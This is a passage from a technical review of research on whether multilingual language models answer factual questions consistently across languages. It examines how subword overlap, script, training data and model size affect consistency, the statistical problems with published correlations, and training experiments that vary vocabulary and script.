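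Qi and colleagues measured subword overlap both on the BMLAMA test questions, which consist largely of names, and on Flores, which consists of ordinary sentences. Using Flores instead of BMLAMA lowers the correlation between overlap and agreement only from 0.80 to 0.79 for XLM-RoBERTa-large on 17 languages, and by 0.07 to 0.09 for the three models on 53 languages. The correlation therefore doesn't depend on measuring overlap on the test questions. Shared names may still contribute to it, because the languages that share many subwords in Flores are mostly the same ones whose names match in BMLAMA.

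The study of OLMo, which used questions from KLAR, gives more direct evidence. It reports how many answers are spelled the same as in English. A separate check removed every fact whose subject and answer both matched their names in another of the 12 languages. The last column below shows the share of the remaining questions that OLMo answered correctly. Both percentages are calculated from counts in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*.

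| Language | Script | Indo-European | Answers spelled as in English | Correct after removing identical facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Latin | Yes | 28% | 60% |
| Spanish | Latin | Yes | 20% | 53% |
| Catalan | Latin | Yes | 16% | 40% |
| Turkish | Latin | No | 14% | 37% |
| Russian | Cyrillic | Yes | 1% | 31% |
| Chinese | Chinese | No | Under 1% | 26% |
| Ukrainian | Cyrillic | Yes | 2% | 22% |
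| Korean | Korean | No | Under 1% | 20% |
| Japanese | Japanese | No | Under 1% | 18% |
| Arabic | Arabic | No | 0% | 18% |
| Greek | Greek | Yes | 2% | 17% |

The four languages in Latin script still rank highest after the facts in which both names are identical are removed, and Turkish is still 20 points ahead of Greek, so those facts cannot explain the whole difference. Similar names may still contribute, because the remaining facts include some in which only one of the two names matches and some with near matches, such as the Catalan "Bulgària" and the Turkish "Bulgaristan".

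The last column gives accuracy, not consistency, but the two are closely linked in this model. In the paper, a language's COverlap with English rose and fell with the model's accuracy in that language throughout training, because OLMo almost always recalled in English the facts it recalled in the other language.

Shared spelling also isn't necessary for a correct answer. OLMo answered 210 of the Arabic questions correctly, although none of the Arabic answers look like the English ones. The model could have learned those facts from Arabic text or connected the Arabic names with what it had learned in English.

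### Training data and accuracy

Languages in Latin script also tend to have more training data, which could explain much of their agreement. The BLOOM-3b scores for four languages paired with English illustrate the problem:

| Language paired with English | Script | Supported by BLOOM | RankC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Latin | Yes | 52% |
| Vietnamese | Latin | Yes | 49% |
| Hungarian | Latin | No | 26% |
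| Greek | Greek | No | 24% |

Hungarian uses the Latin alphabet, as Vietnamese does, but it scores well below Vietnamese and only two points above Greek. Training data explains these four scores better than script does, but it doesn't explain everything. Qi and colleagues also found that Turkish, another unsupported language, agreed well with Western European languages in BLOOM-3b.

They also cite BLOOMZ-3b, a version of BLOOM-3b trained further to follow instructions, as evidence for the role of vocabulary. Its pattern of high and low scores across language pairs is almost the same as BLOOM-3b's, which they attribute to the identical tokenizer. But BLOOMZ-3b started from BLOOM-3b's trained weights, so it also inherited what the original model had learned in each language, and the similarity would be just as likely if training data were the main cause.

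Accuracy, like training data, is hard to separate from script. XLM-RoBERTa-large answers correctly between 31.3% and 46.8% of the time in the eight Latin-script languages of BMLAMA-17 and between 23.4% and 31.1% of the time in the other nine, so the two ranges do not overlap. Because higher accuracy makes matching answers more likely, some of the agreement among Latin-script languages would occur even if script itself had no effect.

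Holding accuracy constant could remove part of the effect in question. A model may be accurate in Spanish because it can use facts it learned in English. If shared subwords make this possible, comparing only languages with equal accuracy would hide some of the subwords' benefit. Controlling for the amount of training text in each language avoids this problem, because developers choose that amount before training.

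However, it is difficult to count the training text for an individual fact. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* counted the training documents in which a fact's subject and answer appear together. At the end of training, the logarithm of this count had a correlation of 0.93 with the probability of a correct answer. But a document containing "France" and "Paris" counts toward both the English and the French version of the fact, whichever language it is in. Shared spelling therefore raises a fact's count as well as the overlap between the languages. The count still predicted correct answers within each language after the paper removed facts spelled identically across languages.

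Researchers could deal with differences between languages more generally by giving each language its own term in a regression:

RankC(l, l′) = u(l) + u(l′) + β₁ × overlap + β₂ × same script + β₃ × genetic similarity + error

The term u(l) captures how well language l agrees with other languages in general, including any effect of its training data. The coefficient β₁ then shows whether pairs with high overlap agree more than expected from their script, their family and the two languages' individual terms. For example, if the model handles Greek badly in every pair, u(Greek) accounts for that, so it doesn't inflate the apparent effect of overlap.

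### Why the p-values are too small

The correlations come with extremely small p-values. For XLM-RoBERTa-large on 53 languages, the genetic correlation of 0.28 has a p-value of 5 × 10⁻²⁶. The usual calculation starts from:

t = r × √((n − 2) / (1 − r²))

With n = 1,378, t is about 10.8, which gives a p-value of roughly the published size. This calculation treats each language pair as independent evidence, but there are only 53 languages, and each appears in 52 pairs. If a model handles Tamil badly, all 52 pairs with Tamil score low. The pairs in BMLAMA-17 overlap in the same way, with each language appearing in 16 of the 136 pairs.

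The Mantel test takes this into account. It starts with two square tables that have the languages as both rows and columns. One contains the RankC scores and the other contains the similarities. The test has four steps:

1. Calculate the correlation between the two tables, counting each pair once.
2. Shuffle the names of the languages in one table, moving each row together with its column. Greek might receive all of Spanish's similarities, for instance, and Spanish those of Korean.
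3. Calculate the correlation again and repeat the shuffling many times, for example 9,999 times.
4. Count the shuffles that give a correlation at least as high as the real one, add 1, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1.

The result is the p-value for a positive correlation. Shuffling whole languages keeps each language's scores together, so each shuffled table has the same dependence between pairs as the original.

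Suppose a study covers English, Spanish, Greek and Korean. Only English and Spanish share a script, and their RankC is 50%, while the other five pairs each have 20%. The correlation between RankC and a shared script is 1, and the usual formula gives a p-value of zero. But four languages form only six pairs, so randomly shuffling the languages matches the shared script to the pair with the 50% RankC one time in six. Testing all 24 possible orders therefore gives a p-value of 0.17, which is no evidence of a connection.

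With 17 or 53 languages, a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 between RankC and overlap would probably remain significant. The correlations with grammar, which range from 0.14 to 0.22 on the 53 languages, are much less secure, even though the usual formula gives the smallest of them a p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁷.

A Mantel test would not separate the possible causes of agreement between languages. If the languages in Latin script also have the most training data, both script and training data could correlate significantly with agreement.

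## Comparisons of small and large models

Developers often release a model in several sizes that share a tokenizer and much of their training text, so comparing these sizes avoids some of the differences that complicate comparisons between languages. The claim that larger models are hardly more consistent goes back to a 2023 study by Qi and colleagues of four BLOOM models with 560 million to 3 billion parameters. Across these models, the average RankC over 17 languages rose by only about two points. Qi and colleagues state in their abstract that greater size does not improve consistency, but they warn in the body of the paper that the pattern "cannot be safely generalized to other models".

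They later added BLOOM-7.1b, the largest model their hardware could run, along with LLaMA-7b and BLOOMZ-3b, the version of BLOOM-3b trained to follow instructions. The last column below subtracts 15.8, the average RankC of unrelated rankings of ten candidates.

| Model | RankC | Accuracy | RankC above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560m | 23.1 | 21.1 | 7.3 |
| BLOOM-1.1b | 23.9 | 22.9 | 8.1 |
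| BLOOM-1.7b | 24.8 | 24.8 | 9.0 |
| BLOOM-3b | 25.2 | 26.0 | 9.4 |
| BLOOM-7.1b | 26.3 | 27.8 | 10.5 |
| BLOOMZ-3b | 24.3 | 23.9 | 8.5 |
| LLaMA-7b | 28.5 | 28.5 | 12.7 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-large | 32.0 | 32.5 | 16.2 |
| mT5-large | 32.3 | 33.4 | 16.5 |

From the smallest BLOOM model to the largest, RankC rose by 3.2 points, or 14% of its starting value, and accuracy rose by 6.7 points, or 32%. But blind guessing would already give a RankC of about 16% and an accuracy of about 10%. Measured from those levels, RankC rose by 44% and accuracy by 60%. Accuracy still grew faster, but a 44% increase in RankC is hard to describe as no improvement. The true increase may be larger, because a model that can rule out some candidates without knowing the fact would start from a RankC above 16%.

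The average RankC also includes many languages in which accuracy improved little with model size. BLOOM supports only seven of the 17 languages. In those seven, average accuracy rose from 25.4% to 38.0% between the smallest and largest models. In the other ten, it rose only from 18.1% to 20.7%, presumably because the training data contained too little text in them for extra parameters to help. These ten languages affect most of the average, since 115 of its 136 language pairs include at least one of them. Comparing only the 21 pairs of supported languages would be a fairer test of the effect of size.

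Size also explains little of the difference between the models in the table. XLM-RoBERTa-large has about 550 million parameters and mT5-large has 1.2 billion, yet both score higher than LLaMA-7b and BLOOM-7.1b, which each have about 7 billion. LLaMA-7b scores 2.2 points higher than BLOOM-7.1b, which was trained on just over a third as much text. This difference in score is two thirds as large as the increase from BLOOM-560m to BLOOM-7.1b.

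### Why consistency rises with accuracy

Qi and colleagues describe consistency as independent of accuracy, but the nine models in their table rank in the same order on both measures. The correlation between average RankC and average accuracy is 0.98, calculated from the table rather than reported in the paper. Six of the nine models belong to the BLOOM family, so they don't provide nine independent data points. The correlation also doesn't show whether accuracy predicts which language pairs agree within one model.

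BLOOMZ-3b fits the same pattern, although Qi and colleagues use it to argue for independence. Its accuracy is 2.1 points lower than BLOOM-3b's, and its RankC is 0.9 points lower. Among the BLOOM models of different sizes, RankC changed by about half a point for each point of accuracy, so a drop of 0.9 is about what the lower accuracy would predict.

RankC doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so a model that made the same mistakes in every language could have a RankC of 100% and an accuracy of zero. But in practice the two measures are likely to rise together.

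Each question has one correct candidate and about nine wrong ones. A model's answers in two languages always match if both are right, but match only about one time in nine if both are wrong and the mistakes are random.

A rough calculation shows how much of BLOOM's increase this could explain. Let a be the model's accuracy in its stronger language and b its accuracy in the weaker one. If success in one language has no bearing on success in the other, the share of matching first choices is:

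matching share = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/9

The correct answers overlap as much as possible if the model gets everything right in the stronger language that it gets right in the weaker one. The share is then:

matching share = b + (1 − a)/9

If the lower ranks are unrelated, a question scores about 83% on average when the first choices match and 8% when they differ. Applying this to the published accuracies for each of the 136 language pairs gives the following averages:

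| | BLOOM-560m | BLOOM-7.1b | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| RankC if correct answers are independent | 16.8 | 18.4 | 1.6 |
| RankC if correct answers overlap fully | 27.7 | 30.0 | 2.3 |
| Measured RankC | 23.1 | 26.3 | 3.2 |

Higher accuracy alone would therefore explain between half and about 70% of the increase in consistency. The rest could come from more shared mistakes, more similar rankings of the lower-placed candidates, or more overlap between the correct answers. The size of this remainder is uncertain because the calculation assumes random mistakes and exactly ten candidates. But the calculation does not suggest that consistency lagged behind accuracy as BLOOM grew, and consistency may have risen slightly more than higher accuracy alone would explain.

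### Larger versions of XLM-RoBERTa, mT5 and Llama

*Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* tests a wider range of sizes: XLM-RoBERTa from 0.3 to 10 billion parameters, mT5 and mT0 from 0.6 to 3.7 billion, and Llama 3 at 1 and 8 billion. It again uses RankC on English sentences in which only the subject's name is translated. It concludes that greater size offers "limited gain" in consistency.

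The paper presents the results by size as charts, without exact scores, so how limited the gain is remains hard to judge. It also doesn't account for whether the answers are correct, so the results cannot show whether consistency rose more or less than accuracy. The comparisons come fairly close to isolating the effect of size for XLM-RoBERTa and mT5, because the developers trained all sizes within each series on the same multilingual corpus. The Llama models are less comparable, since Meta made the smaller one by cutting down the larger one and training the result further.

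The paper also examines the models' most likely answers after each layer, one of the successive steps in which a model processes text. In the smaller Llama model, agreement between the answers for English names and those for their Arabic or Tamil equivalents declined through the layers. In the larger model, agreement recovered from the middle layers onward but dropped again in the last. This suggests that the larger model connects more of the Arabic and Tamil names with the right facts, but that something in the final layer still makes the answers differ between languages.

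### Newer families on the KLAR facts

The results of Liu and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the original claim. They measured COverlap on the KLAR facts at three sizes in each of four model families. Both accuracy and COverlap rose at every step in every family. The table gives the values for the smallest and largest models:

| Family | Parameters | Accuracy | COverlap | COverlap adjusted for accuracy |
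|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1B → 12B | 51% → 73% | 51% → 78% | 0.26 → 0.48 |
| Llama 3 | 1B → 8B | 53% → 71% | 54% → 74% | 0.28 → 0.42 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7B → 8B | 48% → 65% | 49% → 67% | 0.25 → 0.36 |
| OLMo 2 | 1B → 13B | 27% → 43% | 27% → 39% | 0.14 → 0.16 |

Higher accuracy raises COverlap by itself, so the last column adjusts for accuracy. The adjusted score is 0 when overlap matches what independent correct answers would produce, and 1 when overlap is complete. The adjustment assumes that each model is equally accurate in every language. The adjusted score still rises in all four families, and it nearly doubles for Gemma.

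Part of that rise may have other causes. COverlap can only approach 100% if the model is about equally accurate in both languages, so a larger model would score higher if its accuracy became more even. Differences in difficulty between questions also raise the overlap, and the size of this effect can change as a model improves. Even so, the results for these models don't support the idea that consistency stays flat as size increases.

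OLMo gained much less than Gemma from a similar increase in size. OLMo's training data is mainly English, while Gemma's is highly multilingual. Like the results for BLOOM's unsupported languages, this suggests that additional parameters help most in languages where the model has enough text to learn from.

Gemma 3 12B's higher consistency could come from its size or from its larger amount of training text. It has 12 times as many parameters as Gemma 3 1B, and Google trained it on about 12 trillion subwords, compared with about 2 trillion for the smaller model.

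### Quiz questions in six languages

Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, tested 30 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 3,300 quiz questions from their dataset TriviaRoomQA, each in English, French, Italian, German, Spanish and Dutch. A model chooses the most probable of four answers. They concluded that models with more than 20 billion parameters are generally more accurate than smaller ones but still inconsistent across languages.

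Comparing two sizes from the same family gives a more detailed picture. The averages and gaps below are calculated from the published accuracies:

| Family | Parameters | Average accuracy | Gap between best and worst language, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8B → 70B | 47% → 60% | 8 → 8 |
| Apertus | 8B → 70B | 56% → 62% | 4 → 7 |
| OLMo 3 and 3.1 | 7B → 32B | 33% → 38% | 6 → 12 |
| Granite 4.1 | 8B → 30B | 40% → 46% | 8 → 10 |
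| Qwen3.5 | 9B → 27B | 41% → 47% | 4 → 5 |
| Gaperon | 8B → 24B | 42% → 41% | 11 → 9 |
| EuroLLM | 9B → 22B | 44% → 50% | 5 → 9 |

The larger model is more accurate in six of the seven families and slightly less accurate in the seventh, Gaperon. Gaperon is also the only family in which the larger model has a smaller gap between its best and worst languages. This gap doesn't measure whether a model's answers agree across languages, because a model could be equally accurate in French and Dutch while getting different questions right in each.

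Mosolova and Seddah therefore also counted the questions that a model answered correctly in some languages but not in all six. On average, this was 52% of the questions. The figure sounds high, but guessing could produce it even if the models could use everything they know in every language. The 30 models have an average accuracy of about 48%. A model would reach that by knowing 30% of the answers in all six languages and guessing the other 70%:

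0.30 + 0.70 × 0.25 ≈ 0.48

For a question it guesses separately in each language, the chance of being right in some languages and wrong in others is:

1 − 0.75⁶ − 0.25⁶ = 82%

Such a model would answer 57% of all the questions inconsistently (0.70 × 82%), more than the 52% that Mosolova and Seddah found. Real guesses are probably similar across languages, because a model may find the same option familiar in all of them. That would lower the expected figure, so some of the inconsistency could come from real gaps in knowledge, but the 52% alone doesn't show how large those gaps are.

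Guessing also makes a more accurate model look more consistent. By the same calculation, a model with the average accuracy of Apertus 70B would answer about 41% of the questions inconsistently, compared with 73% for one with the average accuracy of OLMo 3 7B. A comparison of model sizes on this measure would have to account for that difference.

Dividing the models at 20 billion parameters doesn't separate the effect of size from that of training data either. Salamandra 7B scored between 55% and 62% in the six languages, well above the 40% to 44% of TildeOpen 30B. Salamandra's training data contained more than 12 trillion subwords, while TildeOpen's contained fewer than 10 trillion. The two models also differ in other ways, but the comparison shows that a model with about a quarter of the parameters can score much higher.

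### Gaps between home and foreign languages

Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, reported a clear benefit from size. They asked 14 models about 800 questions in each of 13 languages, such as which country Mumbai is in. Each language is paired with one country, for example Hindi with India. This lets them compare a model's error rate on facts about a country in that country's language, e₁, with its error rate on such facts in the other languages, e₂. Their transfer score depends on the difference:

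transfer score = 2 × (1 / (|e₁ − e₂| + 1) − 1/2)

The score is 1 if the two error rates are equal and 0 if one is 0% and the other 100%. The following table gives their results for three pairs of models:

| Model | Errors in the country's language | Errors in other languages | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 4.6% | 25.8% | 0.651 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.4% | 9.9% | 0.862 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.0% | 22.3% | 0.705 |
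| Gemma 2 27B | 4.2% | 16.5% | 0.783 |
| Phi-3 14B | 25.1% | 55.6% | 0.535 |
| Phi-4 14B | 12.9% | 30.2% | 0.706 |

Transfer scores rise with size in both Llama and Gemma, but they measure the gap in accuracy between languages, not whether a model gives the same answer in each. A model that was wrong in every language would get a perfect transfer score, even if its wrong answers differed. Aggarwal and colleagues recognize this weakness and combine the transfer score with an accuracy score. Llama 3 70B's combined score is 152% higher than Llama 3.2 1B's.

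The gap between languages can also shrink because a model makes fewer errors overall. Llama's error rate was 21 points higher in the other languages than in the country's own language for the 8B model, and 7.5 points higher for the 70B model, a reduction of about two thirds. But the 8B model was 5.6 times as likely to make an error in the other languages, and the 70B model was 4.2 times as likely. The disadvantage of asking in another language therefore shrank much less in relative terms than the transfer score suggests.

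The two Phi models both have 14 billion parameters, but the newer one's transfer score is 0.17 higher, more than twice the gain from tripling the size of Gemma 2. Microsoft changed the training data and methods between the two versions, so differences in training can matter at least as much as size.

### Larger models that agree less

*Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* reports the least favourable result for large models. It compares Gemma 2 at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 at 3, 7 and 32 billion, using multiple-choice tests of reading comprehension, academic knowledge and common sense. Only part of this material involves recalling facts. The paper describes the larger models as less consistent in one place, and in another as offering little gain in consistency relative to their size and accuracy. Because the first description implies a fall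 and the second a small improvement, the safest reading is that consistency did not improve as much as accuracy.

The paper's measure could produce this result even if the models' chosen answers agreed more often. It uses Spearman's rank correlation, which for a question with four options is:

ρ = 1 − Σ dᵢ² / 10

Here dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of option i. Unlike RankC, the correlation gives the bottom of the ranking as much weight as the top. Swapping the two best options lowers the score from 1 to 0.8, and so does swapping the two worst. If a model chooses the correct answer to every question in both languages but orders the three wrong options at random, its average correlation would be only 0.6, while its RankC would be about 90%. A larger model may become more certain of the right answer without ordering the wrong ones more consistently, and users would not notice the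 inconsistent ordering.

To explain the difference, the paper compares how strongly the models' intermediate layers favour the answer options in the language of the question over their English translations. The middle layers of the smaller models favoured English, while Gemma 2 27B favoured the language of the question from layer 22 onward. The paper suggests that larger models have enough capacity to process each language separately, and so rely less on a representation shared between languages.

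Evidence linking separate processing to lower consistency is mixed. On the reading test, which covers 122 languages, Qwen2.5 3B was less consistent in languages where it relied less on English, with a correlation of −0.4. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the correlation was zero. On the common-sense test, it was −0.9 at both sizes, but that test covers only ten languages. Separate processing may therefore matter less for consistency as models grow, at least on some tasks. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because it uses finished models without holding their training data constant.

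### How far the original claim extends

These comparisons include only models with publicly available weights and at most 70 billion parameters. Hupkes and Bogoychev tested a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, on questions about local topics and measured a COverlap of 0.46. Answers can therefore still differ between languages well above 100 billion parameters, but a single score doesn't show how much size helped. For closed models, including those of 2026, developers seldom publish the number of parameters or describe the training text in detail, so a more consistent model might be larger or might have better multilingual data. None of the results discussed here isolates the effect of size in closed models or in open models above 70 billion parameters.

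The original claim is therefore best limited to the slow rise in average RankC that Qi and colleagues measured across BLOOM models of up to 7.1 billion parameters, mostly in languages that BLOOM does not officially support. The KLAR results for newer model families are evidence against a general rule that larger models are no more consistent. Results from several families and measures support the weaker claim that greater size does not remove inconsistency.

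A better test of the effect of size would train models of several sizes on the same text, in languages with enough data for the larger ones to benefit. It would also compare each model's agreement across languages with the agreement expected from its accuracy in each language. BLOOM, XLM-RoBERTa and mT5 come closest to meeting the training requirement, but the published comparisons of their sizes do not take expected agreement into account.

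## Training experiments that vary vocabulary, script and data

Correlations cannot separate the effects of vocabulary, script and training data, so researchers also train their own models, changing one property at a time.

Observational evidence can mislead even when the full training text is available. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* tested a rule that predicts OLMo will recall a fact if the fact's two names appear together in at least a certain number of documents. The rule was right for 80% to 84% of the facts in Arabic, Greek, Japanese and Korean, but only for 60% to 64% in French, Spanish, Catalan and Turkish. The paper suggests that OLMo transfers many rarer facts from English to languages in Latin script. The difference in accuracy is weak evidence of this transfer, however. In Arabic, the rule missed 209 of the 210 facts that OLMo recalled, and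 it was right 83% of the time only because OLMo failed on most questions and the rule nearly always predicted failure.

### Invented facts in two synthetic languages

Blum and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, avoided this problem by inventing both the facts and the languages. They gave each fictional person a city and year of birth and a city and year of death. They then made two languages out of sentence patterns filled with random words. In one dataset, "1922 cel 117 Aaliyah Anderson top Barcel Sheffield" and "Aaliyah Anderson hat Aust meet V from Wh Sheffield" both mean that Anderson was born in Sheffield. The two languages share only the years and the names of people and cities.

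The researchers varied the share of parallel facts from 0% to 30% while keeping the total amount of training data constant. The model saw parallel facts in every sentence pattern of both languages. It saw each of the other facts in only one language, with at least one of that language's patterns held back. The held-back patterns tested recall within a language, and the other language's patterns tested recall across languages.

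The models had about 2 million parameters, and versions ten times smaller or larger gave similar results. Recall within a language exceeded 99%, while recall across languages ranged from 40% to 100%. Random guessing among the 100 cities and 50 years would be right about 3% of the time, so even the weakest models could recall many facts in a language they had not seen them in. One model perfectly recalled years, but not cities, across languages.

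More parallel data improved recall across languages, though some transfer occurred without any. Ten times as many facts or ten times as much training made no difference, but adding sentence patterns helped substantially.

### Why the models separated the languages

Blum and colleagues propose that a model separates two languages if the language of a sentence helps predict the answer and is easy to recognize. Spanish texts, for example, mention Spanish cities more often than German texts do. Before a model has learned where each person was born, it can reduce its errors by guessing a city that is common in the language of the sentence. It therefore learns early to represent the language, and may store the facts separately for each language.

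To test the first condition, they started from a dataset with little parallel data, in which some cities and years happened to be more common in one language. They added new facts in two ways. In the balanced version, the additions made every city and year equally common in both languages. In the imbalanced version, they put the same new facts in the language where the city or year was already more common. The following invented figures show the effect for two cities:

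| Version | Sentences about Bern (first / second language) | Sentences about Madrid (first / second language) | Correct guesses from the language alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 / 40 | 40 / 60 | 60% |
| Balanced | 60 / 60 | 60 / 60 | 50% |
| Imbalanced | 80 / 40 | 40 / 80 | 67% |

Recall across languages was consistently worst with the imbalanced data. The amount of added data cannot explain this, because both versions had the same number of examples. Balancing improved recall even when no fact appeared in both languages. Parallel data may therefore help partly because it makes the language of a sentence less predictive of the answer.

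The second experiment varied how easily the model could recognize the language. When the tokenizer treats each word as one unit, almost any word other than a name or year identifies the language. When it splits text into single characters, the model has to combine many of them to recognize the language. The researchers trained character models on two versions of the same data, one with all the sentence patterns in lowercase and the other with one language's patterns in capitals. The all-lowercase models recalled the most facts across languages at every level of parallel data.

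Comparing the two character versions is fairer than comparing characters with words, because both character versions use the same tokenizer and the same facts. But capitals both make a language recognizable and leave the two languages' sentence patterns with no letters in common, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of easier recognition from that of shared vocabulary. The experiment does show that shared units can help without a shared meaning, since the letters belong to random words.

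### The language unification score

Blum and colleagues also measured whether a model represents the same fact similarly in both languages. They recorded its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a sentence, just before the answer. Let X be the set of activations for one fact in the first language, with one entry per sentence, and Y the set for the same fact in the second. The language unification score is:

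unification = average over facts of sim(X, Y) / sim(X, X)

Here sim is the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. If sentences about a fact have a similarity of 0.9 within a language and 0.45 across languages, the fact's score is 0.5. A score of 1 means changing the language lowers similarity no more than rephrasing the sentence does.

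Across training runs, the score had a correlation of 0.97 with recall across languages. A version based on gradients, which describe how a sentence would change the model's parameters during training, had a correlation of 0.94. In models that later transferred facts poorly, there was a period early in training when sentences in the same language resembled each other more than sentences stating the same fact did.

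The score can help developers choose between models without a separate test in both languages. In 110 runs, it was about as good as a small cross-language test set for identifying good models. But an untrained model also scores about 1 because it doesn't yet distinguish the languages, so the researchers multiplied the score by accuracy within a language to decide when to stop training.

The correlations don't prove that unified representations cause transfer. The share of parallel data also correlates strongly with recall across languages, and a larger share could raise both the score and recall. A stronger test would change the representations directly while keeping the training data fixed.

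### When the names differ too

The two languages use identical names, which makes them more like English and French than English and Greek and limits what these experiments can show about real languages. Blum and colleagues acknowledge this simplification but argue that their main findings do not depend on it.

A larger experiment gives reason to doubt this for languages with different scripts. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, trained models with 360 million and 7 billion parameters on ordinary web text in two languages. They mixed in texts about 2,048 invented facts, such as that Cultramive is a company selling silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, in all 16 combinations. They then tested the models with multiple-choice questions and fitted this regression:

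accuracy in A = α + β_A × (appearances in A) + β_B × (appearances in B)

Their score for transfer from language B to language A is 100 × β_B / β_A. If each English text about a fact raises English accuracy by 0.04 points and each Arabic text raises it by 0.01, the score from Arabic to English is 25%. They report the average of both directions. The score measures how much accuracy transfers, not how often answers agree, but it shows whether agreement can arise from learning a fact in only one language.

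To isolate vocabulary, they trained a model on two copies of English. Both copies used the same tokenizer, but every subword had one identity in the first copy and another in the second, as if the model were reading two languages with identical grammar and no vocabulary in common. The table gives the scores for this and other setups, in the smaller models:

| Languages | Treatment | Transfer score |
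|---|---|---|
| English and English | Separate subwords | −2.6% |
| English and English | 20% of each subword's vector shared | 8.6% |
| English and English | 50% of each subword's vector shared | 82.7% |
| English and English | Identical vectors at the start of training only | 78.6% |
| English and Arabic | None | 0.9% |
| English and Arabic | Arabic words replaced by English ones | 12.6% |
| English and Russian | None | 1.9% |
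| English and Russian | Russian words replaced by English ones | 23.3% |

The model represents each subword with a list of numbers, called its vector. When the two copies of English had separate vectors, a fact learned in one copy did not help the model in the other, and the 7-billion-parameter model did no better (−1.5%). The model learned a similar structure for both copies but did not match each subword to its counterpart. Even when the researchers gave it the matches at the start, it lost part of the benefit during training.

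The failure also persisted when both copies contained the same web text, with a score of −0.1%. The language then gave almost no clue to the content, so the first of the two causes proposed by Blum and colleagues cannot explain the failure. The most likely reason Blum and colleagues' tiny models transferred so much more is that the names were the same in both languages, although the two studies also differ in many other ways. Repeating the synthetic experiment with different names in each language would test this.

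A true transfer score below zero is implausible, so the −2.6% suggests that the scores have random errors of a few points. The regression can also overstate transfer because it fits a straight line, whereas accuracy rises quickly with the first texts and slowly after that. If accuracy rose with ln(1 + N), where N counts a text in the other language as one hundredth of a text, the regression on the same 16 combinations would give a score of about 15%, not 1%. A score near zero is therefore good evidence that little transfers, but 12.6% does not mean that an Arabic text has an eighth of the effect of an English one.

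Gaber and colleagues also trained their models on relatively little text for their size and kept translations of the same document out of the English and Arabic data. Commercial models are trained on far more text, including some translations, and may transfer more facts between languages.

### Shared subwords and shared meanings

The researchers gave Arabic and Russian a common vocabulary by replacing each word with an English equivalent, leaving word order and grammar unchanged. One Arabic sentence became "failed the languages the disjoint in sharing the knowledge". The conversion is reversible, so a user could still read and write Arabic. It raised the transfer score from 0.9% to 12.6% in the smaller model and from 5.9% to 12.5% in the larger one.

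Only the vocabulary changed, so this is much stronger evidence than a correlation would be that shared vocabulary can cause transfer. It is also evidence that other obstacles remain, since identical vocabularies brought the two copies of English close to 100%. These may include grammar, words with no exact equivalent, and names. Words missing from the dictionary, presumably including most of the invented names, were spelled out in Latin letters, so their spelling may not have matched the English.

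The gain depended mainly on the words' meanings. When the researchers shuffled the dictionary so that each Arabic word became an unrelated English one, the score fell to 3.0%. Transliteration, which writes the original words in another alphabet without translating them, scored −0.3%. This is understandable for Arabic and English, because most ordinary Arabic words do not resemble their English translations. The system they used also turns the Arabic name for Paris into "bArys", which a tokenizer will probably split differently from "Paris".

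*Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* also tested transliteration, by writing Arabic and Bengali names in Latin letters within English sentences. Its main text reports no gain in consistency, but its appendix reports that XLM-RoBERTa and XLM-V benefited. Two other models, whose training encouraged them to match words across languages, performed about equally well with either spelling. Transliteration may therefore help a model that does not recognize a name in its original script, but this is tentative because the main text and appendix conflict.

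Results for other tasks are more favourable. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Happiness is Sharing a Vocabulary*, trained 16 models from scratch on four sets of languages, writing the text in one of four ways:

- in its usual script
- in phonetic symbols
- in Latin letters
- in Latin letters scrambled by a different code for each language

They then trained each model further on three tasks: finding names, labelling parts of speech and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The models that used Latin letters did best in 11 of 12 comparisons.

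The scrambled text uses the same letters in every language but no longer shows which words sound alike. It still generally beat the original scripts in languages missing from the initial training, which Jung and colleagues attribute to characters their tokenizers could not represent. Many current tokenizers can represent any character, so models that use them would gain less from a common alphabet. Ordinary Latin spelling had a further advantage because similar-sounding words shared longer subwords. Overlap in longer subwords was associated with better performance, and overlap in single letters with worse performance.

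In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) varied how many subwords two languages shared and whether those subwords had similar meanings. Models with any kind of overlap did better than models with none on tests of inference and reading comprehension, and more overlap generally helped. This seems to conflict with the shuffled-dictionary result, but the tests differ. In a reading test, the answer is in the text, so the model doesn't need to retrieve a fact it learned in another language. Shared subwords with unrelated meanings might help a model process a second language without giving it access to facts learned in the first.

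### The dispute over vocabulary size

A large vocabulary plausibly lowers consistency across languages. Blum and colleagues suggest this happens because a larger vocabulary has room for more whole words, which often belong to a single language and so make the language easier for the model to recognize. They report that Qi and colleagues suspected larger vocabularies may keep larger models from being more consistent. But vocabulary size cannot explain the slow rise in consistency across the BLOOM models, which all use the same vocabulary.

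None of their experiments changes only the size of the vocabulary. Moving from characters to words enlarges the vocabulary, but it also splits the text into fewer units and changes what each unit represents. The comparison of lowercase and capitals tests recognition rather than vocabulary size.

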